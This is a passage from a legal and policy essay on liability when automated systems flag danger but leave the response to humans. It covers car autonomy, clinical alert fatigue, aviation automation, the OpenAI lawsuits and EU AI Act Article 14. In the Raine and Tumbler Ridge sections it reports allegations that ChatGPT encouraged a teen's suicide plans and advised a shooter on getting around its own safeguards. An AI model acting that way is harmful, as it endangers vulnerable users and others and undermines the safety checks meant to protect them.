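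Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, study this problem as a three-stage game in which a lawmaker sets the liability rule, a manufacturer chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers decide how careful to be. More care by either side makes crashes less likely and less severe. In their simulations, drivers may take less care when they think the roads have become safer, but a well-designed comparative negligence rule can counteract this.

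In Di and colleagues' model, however, the human drivers are in other cars, sharing the road with fully autonomous ones. The model leaves out Levels 2 and 3 because including them would require a deep understanding of how people interact with the machine. The result therefore applies to Dana only by analogy. But in her case too, the maker designs the car first and can predict how drivers will respond, so it shouldn't treat their attention as fixed.

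The model also assumes that drivers respond to the threat of liability, but that threat does little to stop a mind from wandering. If liability can't make a driver watch closely, she stays in the left-hand column of the table whatever the law is, and only the maker can cut the $1,000, by spending $100.

As the machine improves, close watching may stop being worth its cost. If better braking reduced a casual driver's expected losses from $300 to $150, the total cost would be $250 with casual watching and still $350 with close watching. A law that required constant attention would then waste $100 of effort per car. It would make more sense to let the driver look away, as conditional automation does, and make the maker responsible for the watching she no longer does.

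## Medical alerts, cockpits and chatbots that flag danger

Hospital software, aircraft and chatbots can also detect a danger and leave the response to a person. How far the reasoning about cars applies to them depends on whether that person has the information, authority, time and training to respond well. Dana had the authority and training but lacked the information and had little time.

### Alert fatigue

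In 2013 a doctor at a children's hospital in San Francisco meant to prescribe one antibiotic tablet for a 16-year-old boy. She entered the dose in milligrams, but the order form was set to milligrams per kilogram, so she ordered 38½ tablets. The software showed overdose alerts to her and later to the pharmacist, but both dismissed them. A robot packed the tablets and a nurse gave them to the boy, who had a seizure but survived. Robert Wachter, who reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015), found that pharmacists at the hospital got pop-up alerts on nearly half of all medication orders.

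The doctor and the pharmacist had the authority, training, time and information they needed, but the information appeared on a screen much like the others they had dismissed that day. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many that don't matter.

A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are correct, because the doctor already knows about the interaction or the patient has taken both drugs for years. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors overrode just over half. They judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. In intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged 82 per cent of overrides appropriate, but actual or potential harm from the drug was about six times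 as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. A plaintiff therefore can't prove carelessness with a hospital's override rate alone.

Adding alerts can make the existing ones less effective. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit.

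More sophisticated software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used model from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Only about one flag in eight was right. Just 183 of the flagged stays involved sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to look into about 38 flags to find one that could have changed the treatment.

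The argument for Dana's $3 chime is therefore weaker in a hospital. A driver might hear one false chime in several years, but a doctor may dismiss dozens of alerts in a shift, and each useless alert makes the doctor less likely to heed the next. A maker of clinical software may be careless if it warns too often, or if it shows a 39-fold overdose in the same kind of alert box as a trivial drug interaction. Hospitals share the responsibility because they usually choose which alerts to switch on, a choice Dana did not have.

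### The learned intermediary rule

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker normally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides on the treatment. Drug makers can often rely on this rule when an injured patient sues them for failing to warn her. The rule's name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals decision. The rule clearly covers prescription drugs and many medical devices, but whether it covers clinical software is less settled.

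No carmaker has an equivalent rule. McGee was not a trained professional, and neither Benavides nor Angulo had chosen him to make judgements for them. A patient, at least in theory, chooses her doctor, who can weigh a warning against facts the software doesn't have.

The rule would protect a software maker less than it seems to. The warning must be adequate, and a maker whose own records show that doctors dismiss nine in ten of its alerts will struggle to prove that a serious warning placed among them was adequate. Many states also confine the rule to claims about warnings, so the patient could still argue that the design was defective. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let a company rely fully on the rule, because the company had advertised its contraceptive directly to women. The rule makes least sense when the doctor can't check the software's answer, because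 it relies on the doctor knowing enough to judge.

American regulation also gives makers a reason to design software that defers to doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. Doctors do not have to carry out that review for the software to qualify, and a doctor with eight minutes per patient may never do so.

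### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor who sees an alert has to consider how following or overriding it would look in court. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting the advice made the doctor look more reasonable when the AI had recommended the standard dose. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose, and giving the standard one instead, did not similarly protect the doctor. Jurors may therefore be less hostile to doctors who follow unusual AI advice than many lawyers assume.

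People judge a doctor more harshly for missing a problem that an AI flagged than for missing one that the AI missed too. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 people a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, compared with 73 per cent when the AI had flagged it. The figures for lung cancer were 64 and 79 per cent. The log from Dana's car would probably have a similar effect on a jury judging its maker, although the radiologist had at least received the warning.

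The researchers also told some participants how often the AI's positive findings were wrong. This brought support for the patient back down to about 49 per cent in the brain-bleed case but had much less effect in the cancer case. Lawyers defending a doctor, or a maker whose car predicted a collision, should therefore present the false alarm rate. Participants read short summaries alone, whereas a real jury would hear experts and deliberate. Still, doctors who expect such reactions may protect themselves by ordering tests after every alert, which would not always be safer for patients.

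### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered a region of storms over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the inconsistent readings caused the flight computers to disconnect the autopilot. The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

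The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable data, not because it had predicted a crash and was leaving it to the crew. The later stall warning is a better example of a system deferring to humans, because the aircraft detected a danger and left the response to the pilots. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned a stall. It then stopped because the software treated speeds below 60 knots as invalid. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, which must have made the right response seem like a mistake.

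The co-pilots had full authority and over four minutes to respond, far longer than the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157. But they had no clear explanation of what had happened and no practice in dealing with it. French investigators found that neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. A legislature could give Dana a generous takeover period and still leave her in the same position if her car handed over control only in situations that she had never faced and that the software could not describe.

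Airliners also have a warning that pilots do follow. If two aircraft are on course to collide, a system called TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before they would collide. In 2002 a Russian crew over Überlingen, Germany, followed a controller's order to descend instead of the system's instruction to climb, and 71 people died. Pilots now train to obey the system even if a controller contradicts it. Crews have to perform only one practised manoeuvre, and everyone knows in advance that the system's instruction prevails.

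### A fighter jet that takes over

Some dangers leave even a trained pilot without the time or ability to act. An F-16 can turn so hard that blood drains from the pilot's brain, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. According to figures the US Air Force has often quoted, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths.

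Since 2014 the Air Force has fitted many F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Its software continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it started an emergency recovery at that moment, and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

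In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his jet dived faster than the speed of sound. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. By the mid-2020s, the system's developer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The company benefits from a high count, but the recordings of individual saves are hard to explain unless the system prevented the crashes.

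The engineers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. It therefore waits until nearly the last moment when a recovery can succeed. An attentive pilot would almost always have pulled up by then. The wait filters out most false alarms and, unlike Uber's one-second delay in Tempe, ends while the software can still prevent the crash. The pilot can override the recovery or switch it off with a control on the stick.

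Avoiding a collision automatically is harder for a car than for an aircraft avoiding the ground. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and an aircraft that pulls up unnecessarily is much less likely to cause a collision than a car that brakes unnecessarily. Lockheed Martin could also give its software the authority to pull up with less fear of lawsuits than a carmaker would have. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor that builds military equipment to the government's reasonably precise specifications, and discloses the dangers it knows about, is generally immune from design-defect claims.

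Machines with the authority to act can also cause crashes. On Boeing's 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2018 and 2019, two crews were unable to regain control after the software activated, and 346 people died. The crews formally had the power to cut it off, but they had not been trained on it and did not clearly understand what it was doing. Letting a machine act on its own is safest when it rarely acts on bad data and its supervisor knows how to stop it.

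### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Conversations with chatbots can continue for months, so a company has far longer to respond to a danger than a driver or pilot does. Its automated checks run in the background, and the person who might respond is usually an employee the user never meets. OpenAI is both the maker and the deployer of ChatGPT.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to a lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" his plans. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane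 Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports a tenfold increase in flags. The parents claim that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

If these allegations are true, the software detected the danger but no one who could help learned of it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that the chatbot directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also argues that he misused the product and that its terms limit its liability (summarized in Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

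The hundred referrals are relevant, but they went only to the person in danger, who may have been unable to act on them. Part of the family's complaint is that nobody else was told. The misuse defence has the same weakness as Tesla's argument about McGee's lockouts, since each flag made the next dangerous conversation easier to foresee. The terms of use may not help much either, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Causation looks like OpenAI's strongest point. The family must show that ending the conversation or alerting someone would probably have saved him, and his earlier history makes that harder to prove.

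Before a jury can consider strict product liability, the court must decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families would have to rely on negligence and similar claims.

No jury has yet decided *Raine*, one of the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The group began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and Focal News counted 33 at the start of December. The newest case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy asked whether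 he should kill himself.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account because of disturbing conversations, but she later opened a second one. Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had considered alerting the police but did not. The company said the account had not met its threshold for doing so, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

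According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026), OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the Canadian police, and the company's leaders overruled them. British Columbia makes the same claim in its own suit, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. This allegation matters more than the flag itself. If it is true, the staff had the information, the training to interpret it and months to act, but unlike Uber's operators they lacked the authority. The company's leaders would have made a deliberate decision, which is closer than inattention to what punitive damages are for.

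Families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI first asked the American court to send the cases to Canada. It argued in a motion, quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), that the cases involve British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. This suggests that OpenAI might also contest causation by arguing that a report in mid-2025 would not have led those institutions to prevent the shooting the following February. The choice of country also affects how much the plaintiffs could recover, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

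In November OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument could limit claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It fits the claim about the police less well, because that claim is about the company staying silent about a threat, not about something it published.

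OpenAI also wanted the chat records kept sealed, but a California judge ordered their release in early December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). There was no sign of a ruling on dismissal by 5 December. The records should help show how specific the threat was. They may also confirm or refute a report by the magazine *Mother Jones*, repeated in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. If it did, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it was a bystander with no duty to act.

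OpenAI also used that defence when a woman sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is much harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

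### Should AI companies have a therapist's duty?

The nearest legal precedent concerns therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that requires breaking the patient's confidentiality.

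Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a released juvenile had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. California's current statute makes therapists liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and they can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court also declined to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself. *Tarasoff* would therefore help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs only if the chats identified a target such as the school, and it would do little for the Raines.

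The case for extending the duty is that an AI company can learn of a planned attack when nobody else does. OpenAI had already paid for the software and the reviewers, so the extra cost of calling the police was tiny compared with eight lives. A company that closes an account after reviewing it has concluded that something is wrong, but the user can open another, as happened here.

However, the duty in *Tarasoff* rests on a special relationship between a trained professional and a patient. A reviewer at an AI company has never met the user and may not be able to tell whether they are describing a real plan or writing fiction. Fear of exposure might also stop people from discussing violent thoughts with anyone. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 per cent, possibly because patients said less or therapists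 avoided dangerous patients. This makes the benefit of a broad duty less obvious, though one study can't settle the matter. Companies might also look less closely at conversations if what they found could lead to a lawsuit, much as carmakers might keep fewer logs.

Attackers are also rare, so even accurate software can flag mostly innocent people. In an invented example, 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. The software flags 90 of the attackers, but it also flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 innocent people. Trained reviewers then read every flagged conversation.

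| | People planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | About 100 million |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Reported by reviewers | 72 | 100 |

If the company sent every flag straight to the police, the police would visit about 111 harmless people for each real planner. If good reviewers checked the flags first, the police would visit fewer than two. But the reviewers would have read some 10,000 private conversations. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users already allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

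Mistaken reports can do serious damage. In 2021 Google's software flagged a photograph of a sick toddler that his father, in San Francisco, had taken for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared the father, but Google permanently closed his account. Self-harm would produce far more reports than violence. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, then more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. Two months earlier it had written that it was not referring such cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in crisis, so it is often better to alert a parent, a contact the user has chosen or a crisis line.

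A duty that began only when a trained reviewer found a credible threat against identifiable people would avoid most of these objections. It would cover the Tumbler Ridge allegations, if the records confirm them, without requiring companies to search every conversation. Similarly, American federal law already requires providers to report child abuse images they become aware of, but does not require them to look for such images.

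### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The safeguards must suit the risk and the context, and cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

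Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together the two articles cover information, authority and training fairly well. But neither sets a minimum amount of time for oversight, and a doctor who has four seconds for each alert can't oversee the system effectively.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

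Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the cases described here. The Act leaves cars and civil aircraft largely to their own safety laws, which the EU must write taking Article 14 into account, and it excludes military systems altogether. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk. A sepsis model probably would be, but an older drug checker that only applies rules written by people may not legally count as AI.

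Complying with Article 14 won't decide who pays after an accident involving a covered system, because the Act leaves compensation to other laws. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a breach could lead a court to presume that the product was defective, but compliance doesn't create a presumption that it wasn't. A maker can escape liability if the law required the defective feature, but Article 14 will rarely do that because it leaves the design to the maker. A hospital could install a compliant system with a working override button, assign a trained doctor to it, and still be negligent for giving her 300 alerts to review in a shift.
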